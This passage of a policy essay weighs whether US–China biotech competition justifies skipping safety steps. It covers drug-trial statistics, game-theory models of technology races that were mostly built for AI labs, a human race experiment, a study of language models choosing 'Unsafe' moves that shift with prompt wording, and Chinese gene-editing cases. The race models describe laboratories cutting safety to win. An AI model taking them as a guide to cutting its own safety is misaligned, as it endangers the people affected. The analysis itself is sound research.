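China has gone through most of this sequence. Its companies once mainly made copies and "me-too" drugs, but now originate many drugs of their own. *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (Ezell and Ostertag, 2026) has the fullest set of figures. It was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants stronger American support for the industry. The data company GlobalData has published figures in *Global Reach* (2026), and GaBI Online's *China now accounts for 20% of global drug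 development* (2026) reports other GlobalData figures. *Efforts in drug innovation bear fruit as nation sees record approvals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes the data firm Citeline.

| Measure | China | United States | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials of the most innovative drugs, 2025 | 30% (5% in 2016) | 33% (45% in 2016) | Ezell and Ostertag |
| Share of first approvals of innovative drugs, 2024 | 38% (3% in 2015) | 40%, North America (54% in 2015) | Ezell and Ostertag |
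| Share of drugs in development, by where the work happens, 2026 | 31% | Over 50% | Ezell and Ostertag |
| Share of drugs in development, by where the company is based | 20% | 40% | GlobalData, in GaBI Online |
| Share of companies doing drug research, 2026 | 19% | 41% | Citeline, in Li |
| Share of the country's own drugs approved in the other country, 2025 | 2% | 22% | GlobalData |

The two counts of drugs in development differ because several countries can share the work on one drug. The last row helps check the approval figures. GlobalData found that only 19 drugs developed by Chinese companies in the past ten years had won approval outside China. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a health data company, counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025, 30 of them only in China (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). IQVIA also found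 that Chinese companies started fewer trials in 2025 than in 2024.

PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby, calculated that in 2025 the average phase 1 trial in China took less than half as long as in the United States and cost 43 per cent less. Ezell and Ostertag attribute much of China's speed to a larger staff of reviewers, faster permission to begin trials and hospitals that enrol patients five to ten times faster than American ones, none of which involves skipping a safety step.

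Foreign companies now pay heavily for Chinese drugs. Ezell and Ostertag report that Chinese companies licensed out drugs in 5 deals worth $2.5 billion in 2015 and in 157 deals worth $135.7 billion in 2025. Lee (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that China's drug regulator put the total for the first quarter of 2026 at a record $60 billion, and that an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Chinese companies accounted for about 69 per cent of the value of the world's biotech deals in the year to June. These totals include money that buyers may never pay. AstraZeneca, for example, paid one Chinese company $1.2 billion upfront for weight-loss drugs and promised up to $13.8 billion more if the drugs reach certain milestones.

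In 2016 the United States had the patents, the money, the trained scientists and nine times China's share of innovative-drug trials, and within nine years its lead had shrunk to three percentage points. That is strong evidence against the claim that a state that falls behind in biotechnology can never recover. Catching up was expensive, however. China began to build the industry in 2007, subsidises research heavily and, according to Ezell and Ostertag, gained some of its knowledge by theft. The United States might not be willing to spend as much if it fell behind. This is a fair argument for racing, but it makes V, the value of winning rather than losing, the cost of catching up instead of a permanent loss. The American lead has also lasted better in some areas than in others. Van der Kley, in *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools*, judges that China is still a fast follower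 in the tools that scientists use to design biological molecules.

### Leading in order to set the standards

Some people who care about safety argue that a careful state should try to lead in gene editing, even if it must accept some risk to do so. The country with the most advanced industry has the experts and examples that others rely on, which helps it shape the rules. Once companies have built factories and trained staff around those rules, changing them is expensive, so they persist. If a careless state leads, its low standards become the world's, and on this view that would cause more harm in the long run than the risks a careful state takes to stay ahead.

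There is good evidence for part of this, because China, as a follower, took on the leaders' safety standards for medicines. Its drug regulator adopted international guidelines on testing medicines that American, European and Japanese regulators and companies had largely written, which brought its system closer to theirs.

But the leaders' influence may not have come from being first with any particular product. The United States accounted for 53 per cent of world drug sales in 2023 and China for 7.5 per cent. A Chinese company that wants American customers must satisfy the FDA whether its drug is the first of its kind or the tenth. Early standards also do not always last. CBS introduced a colour television system that existing black-and-white sets could not receive, and lost to a later, compatible system from RCA. Russia registered a COVID-19 vaccine before anyone else, but other regulators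 did not adopt its standards.

This argument is weak when a country gains its lead by dropping safety steps. If the FDA stops requiring a toxicity study in order to beat China, countries that copy its practice will skip the study too. The agency would also find it harder to persuade a foreign regulator to require a test that it had recently waived. The change would be hard to reverse, even if the adviser says the country will restore its standards once it is safely ahead. A contest with no finish line never reaches that point, and companies that have planned around the shorter process will resist going back.

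A narrower version of the argument could hold. A state might relax a rule that protects only a few consenting patients to gain influence over something that endangers everyone, such as pathogen research. For that to work, leading in gene therapy, for example, would have to give the state influence over the rules for pathogen laboratories. That seems doubtful, because different officials and scientists write those rules.

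### Prizes that one party takes whole

The race argument is strongest when the winner gets everything and the loser gets nothing. A patent on a molecule comes close to that, and so does the prestige of being first. But patients in the losing country can still use a cure, though they may get it later and pay more for it. Licensing deals divide the gains further, since the inventor's country collects a fee while a company elsewhere sells the drug.

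Whether a regulator should drop a toxicity study can depend on whether a rival that finished first would sell the therapy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a therapy is worth 100 to a country's patients and that being first would bring its companies another 10. Dropping the study raises the chance of being first by ten percentage points and adds an expected harm of 5. If the rival would keep the therapy to itself, the country would lose 110 by not being first. Dropping the study is then worth 11 before counting the harm, so the regulator should drop it. If the rival would sell the therapy, and the price and delay would lower its value to the country by 20, the country would lose only 30 by not being first. Dropping the study is then worth 3, which is less than the harm, so the regulator should keep it.

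Patients may still die while the regulator waits for the study, but that reason to hurry does not depend on a rival.

The NSCEB imagines a rival withholding a cancer cure. Such a cure would benefit only one side, and if the threat is realistic, it raises the stakes. But with the numbers above, and assuming the country could not copy the therapy or find another supplier, dropping the study would make sense only if the chance of the rival withholding the therapy were more than one in four.

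## How competition can make unsafe choices pay: models and experiments

A large prize gives a state a reason to hurry, but whether the state also has a reason to skip safety steps depends on what its rivals do. Economists and political scientists study this question with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. They use it to predict where self-interested parties will end up, and in race models that outcome is often bad for all of them.

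Most of the people who built these models were thinking of artificial intelligence. Their results apply to biotechnology only where their assumptions do.

### Buying speed with safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and say the model also suits other technology races with a large reward for finishing first. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team.

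The model subtracts safety from capability, so both are in the same units. If taking every precaution slows a team by a year, then μ = 2 means that the most capable team possible is two years faster than the least capable.

A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

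In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that s, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay put:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The wider the spread in capability, the less a small cut matters.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, because its project succeeds with probability s. Letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × se/μ.
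3. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

The team keeps cutting while the gain exceeds the cost and stops when they are equal. That happens when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

This holds when μ is less than en. Otherwise, no team gains by cutting precautions, so every team takes full precautions (s = 1).

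If each team chooses a safety level s, the risk of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, so the risk is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, so the risk is 80 per cent. Each of five teams is less likely to win than each of two, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With n = 2 teams and an enmity of 0.5, en equals μ and the risk is zero.

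In the 50 per cent case, each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, but its expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/4. In the regulator's inequality, (q − p) × V > R, each side sees a positive gap between q and p because it treats the other's choice as fixed. Once both have cut safety, the gap closes but the added harm remains. Competition can therefore push both parties to cut safety when both would be better off if neither did.

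The invented gene therapy numbers from the previous section show how much the risk of disaster depends on enmity (e). Being first was worth 110 to the country, and suppose a disaster would leave it with nothing. If the rival would keep the therapy to itself, coming second is also worth nothing, so e is 1. If the rival would sell the therapy, coming second is worth 80, so e is 30/110, or about 0.27. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent if the rival would keep the therapy to itself and zero if it would sell it.

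In gene therapy μ is probably large as well, because the difference in how fast Chinese and American hospitals enrol patients can easily outweigh the time a toxicity study takes. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, but a study that runs while the factory is still making the therapy adds no delay.

The disaster in the model is a shared risk, like an escaped pathogen. The derivation changes slightly for a private risk, such as a failed drug trial. Suppose that if a rival wins and harms only its own patients, everyone else is as well off as if it had succeeded. Letting the rival win is then worth 1 − e to a team, and the equilibrium becomes s = 1 − e + μ/n, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.8, the risk is 30 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent when the harm is shared. At e = 1 it is 50 per cent in both cases. Limiting the harm to the winner's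 own patients can therefore weaken the incentive to cut corners but does not remove it.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors also consider the case where every team knows all the capabilities, so the leader must guard against being overtaken by the second team. Let the leader's advantage in capability be Δ and its safety level s. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success and its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and an advantage of 0.1, the leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. If μ is also 1, the average gap between two teams is a third, and the average risk is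 two thirds.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams become reckless. A weak team wins only if its rivals are weaker still, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level s equal to half its capability c, so only a team with the highest possible capability is as careful as every team is when none knows any team's capability, including its own.

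The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a government cannot arrange to know nothing about its own laboratories, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Neither is always safer. Commercial gene therapy is closest to the last column, because companies publish patents and register many of their trials. A secret military programme is closer to the second-to-last column.

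### How much a small lead matters

In the model so far, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for it in a model of two states competing for a military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

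exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10, and over 99 per cent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Premise 3, that safety steps take time that decides the outcome, is largely a claim about m, which sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. If a state with an even chance of winning gains a lead of 0.1 by skipping a safety step, its chance rises by two percentage points when m = 1 and by 23 points when m = 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know at most their own capability, the risk of disaster always rises with m unless that risk is zero. As m approaches 0, neither state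 takes any risk.

Most commercial contests in gene editing probably have low decisiveness, because pioneers often fail and better tools soon appear. In such contests, a regulator who saves a company a year improves its chances only a little. Decisiveness is higher when two companies are close to approval with the same drug for a rare disease, since the first approval can block the second.

Whether openness helps also depends on decisiveness. When rivals' capabilities become public, two states that learn they are far apart compete less, but two that learn they are close both cut safety drastically. In a worked case with high enmity (0.9) and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, even close rivals gain too little from cutting corners for the added danger to outweigh the reduced competition between distant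 rivals.

Another of their results fits pathogen research better than the first model does, because any high-security pathogen laboratory can leak, whichever state finishes its project first. In this version, both states run dangerous tests along the way, so the loser's precautions matter too. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If both sides' precautions count equally, each state in the two-team case halves its safety level, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

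Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider rivals that care less about disasters, as they suggest autocracies may. A state that does care takes fewer precautions when competing with such a rival than when competing with a state like itself. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival cares less. An American official who believes that Beijing is indifferent to Chinese patients' deaths will find a reason to hurry in the model, but the model contains no evidence for that belief.

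The historical examples in the paper are weaker support than the proofs. For instance, the United States responded to the imaginary Soviet missile lead of the late 1950s by building more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965. That fits the idea that a state which thinks it is behind will hurry, but the authors give little evidence that the United States skipped safety tests to build more weapons.

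### The laggard who gambles

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams can gain safety only by giving up speed, because they cannot learn to be both fast and safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states learn in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper. Their model has two states, each at one of three levels of technical knowledge, and a state may advance one level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to cause a disaster, but a state at the third level has mastered the technology and runs no risk.

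In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In one worked case, the laggard's best version so far is crude, with an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard catches up before deploying, it can build an equally capable version with a 1 per cent risk. Whether it waits depends on enmity and on how likely the crude version is to work. If losing is tolerable or the crude version would probably fail, the laggard waits, and the race is safest while the gap lasts. If losing is nearly as bad as a disaster and the crude version has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard deploys it. The leader may then deploy early too, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

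This seems to contradict the earlier result that a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public, but the two models treat waiting differently. In the first model, a team that waits just falls behind, so its only response to a close rival is to cut safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that waits can become safer and more capable, and a state that has caught up has a fair chance of winning without a gamble.

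Biotechnology is more like the second model in this respect. Scientists who waited for base editing, for example, could avoid Cas9's cut through both strands of DNA. The United States and China are also nearly level in trials of innovative drugs, and there is little enmity over most medicines because companies license them between the two countries. Neither government looks much like the desperate laggard. A smaller state that feared attack and was trying to develop a biological weapon would fit that description better.

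In another version of the model, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The leader then has no reason to deploy early to prevent a disaster by the other side, but the main results still hold. Fear of losing is enough to make a state take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

People who feel safer sometimes take more risks, which is called risk compensation. Stafford and his co-authors find that this can cancel out an improvement in safety. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, they vary the chance that a state's most powerful version causes a disaster each time the state deploys it. When that chance is above about 20 per cent, both states can settle on avoiding their most powerful versions. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still holds back, but both states use their most powerful versions if they draw level. Below 17 per cent, both deploy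 the most powerful version they have at every stage.

Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent therefore makes each deployment safer but the race as a whole more dangerous, because both states start to deploy. Further reductions make the race safer. When enmity is greater, states start to deploy at higher levels of risk, so safety improvements are more likely to help. The jumps are sharp partly because the model has only three levels of knowledge, and real governments would probably change their behaviour more gradually.

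In biology, better containment might persuade a government to fund experiments on dangerous viruses that it would have refused to allow in an ordinary laboratory. If the new containment is only slightly better, the total chance of a leak could rise. This does not justify dropping a toxicity study, because the study gives the regulator information that may be a reason to stop, and does not make the therapy safer by itself.

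### Danger as a reason for restraint

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that a greater shared danger can make restraint easier, even though the race argument is often most urgent when the danger is greatest. They model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only once either company's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge.

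A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. It can race, which means going at full speed for ever, or pace itself, which means keeping level with safety knowledge. If both pace themselves, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one does, it gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival pulls ahead. The outcome depends on how these losses compare with the danger of racing, which the authors express as an average rate of disaster:

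- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing for ever is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one of their examples the rate is 0.9, so both companies would earn more by pacing themselves, but each will still race if it expects the other to. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, because a company then gives up less by staying level with safety knowledge.

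These results count against a common version of the race argument, in which the danger is so great that a state must not let its rival develop the technology first. If the disaster would ruin both sides, the rival also has a reason to slow down. But the rival must believe in the danger and expect the other state to slow down too.

Hidden work makes restraint harder because a company that develops in secret can build a longer lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, provided that the rate of disaster never rises above the upper boundary, restraint lasts only if rivals discover hidden work soon enough. Armstrong et al. found instead that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, because the teams in their model choose once and cannot react. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can base their restraint on what they see the other doing, which is also why governments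 consider pacts to share knowledge.

The authors built the model for companies but think it might apply to competition between the United States and China over AI. In biotechnology, its assumption that a disaster would hit every competitor best fits research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Even there, a disaster would probably not end both states' prospects, so they would have less reason for restraint than the companies in the model.

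The model fits gene therapy poorly. A death in one company's trial does not shut down its competitors, although it can harm them. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in an American gene therapy trial in 1999, the whole field suffered for years. If companies lose little from each other's accidents, the shared danger is too small to deter them from racing, even if the danger to patients is large. This is because patients' deaths count in the model only through lost profits. A regulator whose job is to take those deaths into account has a reason for caution that the companies lack.

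### How much of the rush comes from the prize

Competitors may hurry because they want the prize or because others bear part of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons. In Gan's setup, three AI laboratories decide how much of their computing power to use for making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy all three, and a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

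In the model, when the three laboratories race, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. If the prize no longer depended on the order in which they finished, but each laboratory still chose its own pace, the period would last 55 months and the chance would be 12 per cent.

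The prize's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize first makes it appear to account for nearly all of the gap. If each laboratory instead counts the full harm its research does to the others but still competes for the prize, the chance is 33 per cent. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm it does will run a much larger risk for the same prize.

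The chance of catastrophe also depends on how decisive the contest is. In the basic case, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, and the chance is 75 per cent. If the contest were half as decisive, the chance would fall to 49 per cent, and if it were twice as decisive, it would rise to 81 per cent. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance would fall to about 54 per cent. The laboratories would also put more of their computing power into capability, which would offset part of the benefit, much as in risk compensation.

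Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the decisiveness so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. This method attributes to the contest any speed that the other causes don't explain, so the figures are illustrations, not estimates. The direction of the result is more useful than its size. Gene therapy competitors share little of each other's harm, so the main reason they might hurry is the prize for arriving first. A licence that pays the second company, or a rule that lets several companies sell treatments for the same disease, would reduce that pressure without changing any safety step.

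### An experiment with paid volunteers

People often behave differently from the calculating parties in models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them as companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the other player chose.

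The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. After the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A setback did not reduce the other player's earnings.

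The incentives are easiest to see in a race of nine rounds, which is the average length. The rules give a player these expected earnings, in units of play money:

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |
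| The player always chooses Safe, the rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent, two cautious players do far better than two reckless ones. But a single Unsafe move against a cautious rival breaks the tie and wins the whole prize at little risk. The game has the highest possible decisiveness, since a lead of half a step is enough to win.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 338 of them, who made 2,888 choices from the second round on. The data supported neither of the two sets of predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the shares of Unsafe choices were practically the same, at 56.4 and 55.8 per cent. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe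 choices, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10 per cent risk group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. Its members chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. The lower risk may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways, including nationality. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent risk group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent risk group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant.

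The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions, so they searched for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe move was associated with more than twice the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round. The kind of analysis the researchers had planned in advance allows each pair its own general level of recklessness. In that analysis, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have contained two reckless players, which could produce the same pattern without imitation.

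The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker still, although the paper takes its title from this idea. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). In simpler versions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The idea is still plausible, because the paper reviews earlier tournament experiments in which people often took more risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the prize, and this experiment adds weak support.

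### The same race with language models

In August 2026 a larger team, including both of those researchers, had AI language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. The models' average share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for the humans.

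The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while GPT-5-nano's games fell almost entirely into three, each made up mostly of Safe moves. The model's low average therefore came from nearly uniform caution, while the human average came from a mixture of cautious and reckless people. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but some models' choices followed the level of risk more closely.

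It isn't clear that the models understood the game. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on short descriptions of a company's boss. Changing the boss from the most cautious to the most risk-loving of six types raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human volunteers, a measured taste for risk made almost no difference.

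These findings are a reason not to substitute language models for human players in race experiments. A researcher could get nearly any level of recklessness by choosing a different model or rewriting a sentence of the instructions. Pham and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested.

### From volunteers to governments

Every volunteer in both experiments had a rival, and the researchers changed only the maximum risk. The experiments therefore cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe choices. Many volunteers might have chosen Unsafe anyway, since it paid more in every round. A better test would give some volunteers the same choices and risks without a rival.

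The private risk in the game resembles that of a company testing a gene therapy, but a volunteer who chose Unsafe risked only their own winnings, while an official who drops a toxicity study puts a patient at risk. Officials might be more reckless than the volunteers because the harm would fall on someone else. They might also be more careful, because a life is at stake rather than two pounds, and because they may have to answer to a court, a newspaper or a parent.

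Shared risk changes a state's incentives in conflicting ways. A state that runs a dangerous pathogen laboratory bears only part of the possible harm, so it has less reason to be careful. Its rival's recklessness also endangers it, so it could gain from an agreement in a way the volunteers could not. It may even want to finish first to stop a careless rival from continuing. An experiment in which each player's setback harms only that player includes none of these effects. A researcher could study them with a small rule change that makes a setback wipe out both players' earnings.

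Governments also decide differently from individuals. A regulator works with advisory committees and written standards and can negotiate with a foreign counterpart, whereas the volunteers were anonymous and could not speak to each other, which makes trust difficult. Groups can avoid some mistakes that individuals make, but they can also find it harder to admit that a race is not worth running once careers and budgets depend on it. The experiment does not show which of these effects is stronger.

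The finding most likely to apply to states is that people tend to match a rival's unsafe move, which also fits the models in which each side's choice depends on the other's. But the volunteers saw exactly what their rival had chosen after every round, and governments usually can't. An official in Washington who wants to know whether a Chinese hospital skipped a study has to rely on journal articles, news reports and intelligence, as does an official in Beijing who wonders about an American laboratory. If governments match what they believe their rivals are doing, a false report that one side has dropped a safety step could lead the other to drop it.

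## Why safety steps were skipped in Chinese gene-editing trials

Only a few Chinese gene-editing trials are publicly documented well enough to show why people skipped safety steps. For each, it helps to know which step was missing, who decided to go ahead without it, and whether that person was trying to beat another country.

### The cancer trial in Chengdu

On 28 October 2016, doctors at West China Hospital in Chengdu infused a lung cancer patient with the patient's own immune cells, which they had edited with CRISPR-Cas9. The edit disabled the gene for PD-1, a protein that tumours use to switch immune cells off. This was the first reported use of CRISPR-edited cells in a person. Carl June, a cancer researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who was preparing a similar trial, told Nature that the news would set off "Sputnik 2.0", a biomedical contest between China and the United States,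 which he expected to produce better treatments.

An advisory panel of the US National Institutes of Health approved June's trial in its first review on 21 June 2016, two weeks before the Chengdu hospital's ethics board approved the trial there. But June's team also needed clearance from the FDA and its own university, and it did not treat its first patients until 2019. The Chengdu doctors needed no permission from China's national drug regulator. They had hoped to begin in August and were delayed only because the cells took longer to grow than expected.

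The Chengdu trial lacked a review by anyone outside the hospital, but it kept many other safeguards. Lu You, the oncologist in charge, said that the hospital's own review had taken half a year. A company checked the edited cells before the doctors infused them, and the doctors planned to treat only ten patients, mainly to look for side effects. Regulation also explains only part of the delay to June's trial, because his team edited three genes instead of one and also gave the cells a new receptor.

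Both trials had reassuring safety results. In April 2020 Lu's team reported in Nature Medicine that none of its 12 patients had suffered a severe side effect from the cells and that unintended edits were rare. The Chengdu hospital had made headlines by treating the first patient, but it did not keep its lead. June's team started more than two years later and published its results, from three patients, two months before Lu's.

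Other Chinese hospitals were less thorough. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that doctors in China had treated at least 86 people with edited cells, and that a cancer hospital in Hangzhou had approved its trial in an afternoon. This speed doesn't show that the doctors were racing Americans. The talk of a contest between nations came from Lu's American competitor. Lu himself told Nature that he hoped to be first but cared more about getting good data, which an ambitious scientist anywhere might say.

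### He Jiankui's edited babies

In June 2017 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a new university in Shenzhen, met the first couples for an experiment in heritable gene editing. The men had HIV, which they controlled with drugs. He Jiankui planned to edit the couples' embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. News broke in November 2018 that twin girls had been born and that another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo.

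He Jiankui's experiment had little medical purpose. Fertility clinics can wash HIV off sperm, so the children were in no real danger of catching it from their fathers. One twin had the edit in only one of her two copies of the gene, so it would not protect her anyway. He also knew he was leaving safety problems unsolved, because in January 2017 he had told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving them would be extremely irresponsible.

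It is still unclear whether any ethics committee reviewed He Jiankui's plan. Cohen's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* describes an application to a Shenzhen hospital, dated 7 March 2017, with the signatures of seven committee members. The committee's chair had been a director of He's DNA sequencing company. After the news broke, the hospital denied that the committee had ever met to discuss the experiment and said that the signatures were probably forged.

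The state had helped He Jiankui's career. Shenzhen's Peacock Plan, which recruits Chinese researchers from abroad, reportedly gave him $6 million to set up there, and in January 2017 he entered a prestigious national talent programme. STAT, an American health news outlet, reported in 2019 that project documents listed China's science ministry as a funder. But investigators in Guangdong province said he had raised the money himself and evaded supervision. Their account is hard to check because they released no documents and did not give their names.

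Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing. They included the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who objected and asked not to hear more. Cohen also obtained a text message in which He said he had discussed the timing of the announcement with "Mayor Xie", whom two associates identified as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. At least one local official may therefore have known before the public did, but this does not show that officials ordered the work. It would also be odd for a Chinese project aimed at beating the United States to let so many Americans know about it, including He's doctoral adviser, who attended a consent meeting.

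He Jiankui's ethics application said his team hoped to stand out in international competition, and predicted the greatest achievement since in vitro fertilisation, which had earned a Nobel Prize. This seems to reflect a scientist's ambition for a prize more than rivalry between states. The Guangdong investigators also blamed the pursuit of "personal fame and gain". In December 2019 a Shenzhen court jailed him for three years. Citeline's *Controversial China Gene Editing Scientist's New Activities Prompt Criticism, Support* summarises the grounds as forged data and unapproved procedures.

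### The girl in Shanghai

The Shanghai trial is the best documented of these cases. Brendan Borrell uncovered it in July 2026 in an investigation for Science and Retraction Watch, and his *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* describes how it began. Shanghai's government then ran its own inquiry, and CCTV News published the full findings in *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026).

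The patient was a six-year-old girl with Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a developmental disorder caused in her case by a single wrong letter of DNA. Her symptoms were mild. She attended kindergarten and spoke in simple sentences, but was falling behind the other children. Her parents approached Qiu Zilong, a well-known neuroscientist at a research institute of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who agreed to develop a base editor for her. She would be the first person to receive a gene-editing therapy aimed at the brain.

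| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The parents contact Qiu Zilong |
| 21 December 2024 | Qiu's team submits its paper on animal experiments to Nature |
| 2 January 2025 | Xinhua Hospital's ethics committee approves the trial |
| February 2025 | The safety report on monkeys is complete |
| 20 February 2025 | The family signs the consent form |
| 24 March 2025 | Doctors inject the therapy |
| 31 March 2025 | The girl dies |
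| 2 April 2025 | The ethics committee blames the therapy and ends the trial |
| September 2025 | A district health department fines the hospital about $3,600 |
| 18 February 2026 | Nature publishes the paper, which does not mention her |
| 23 July 2026 | Science publishes Borrell's investigation |
| 13 November 2026 | Shanghai's government publishes its findings |

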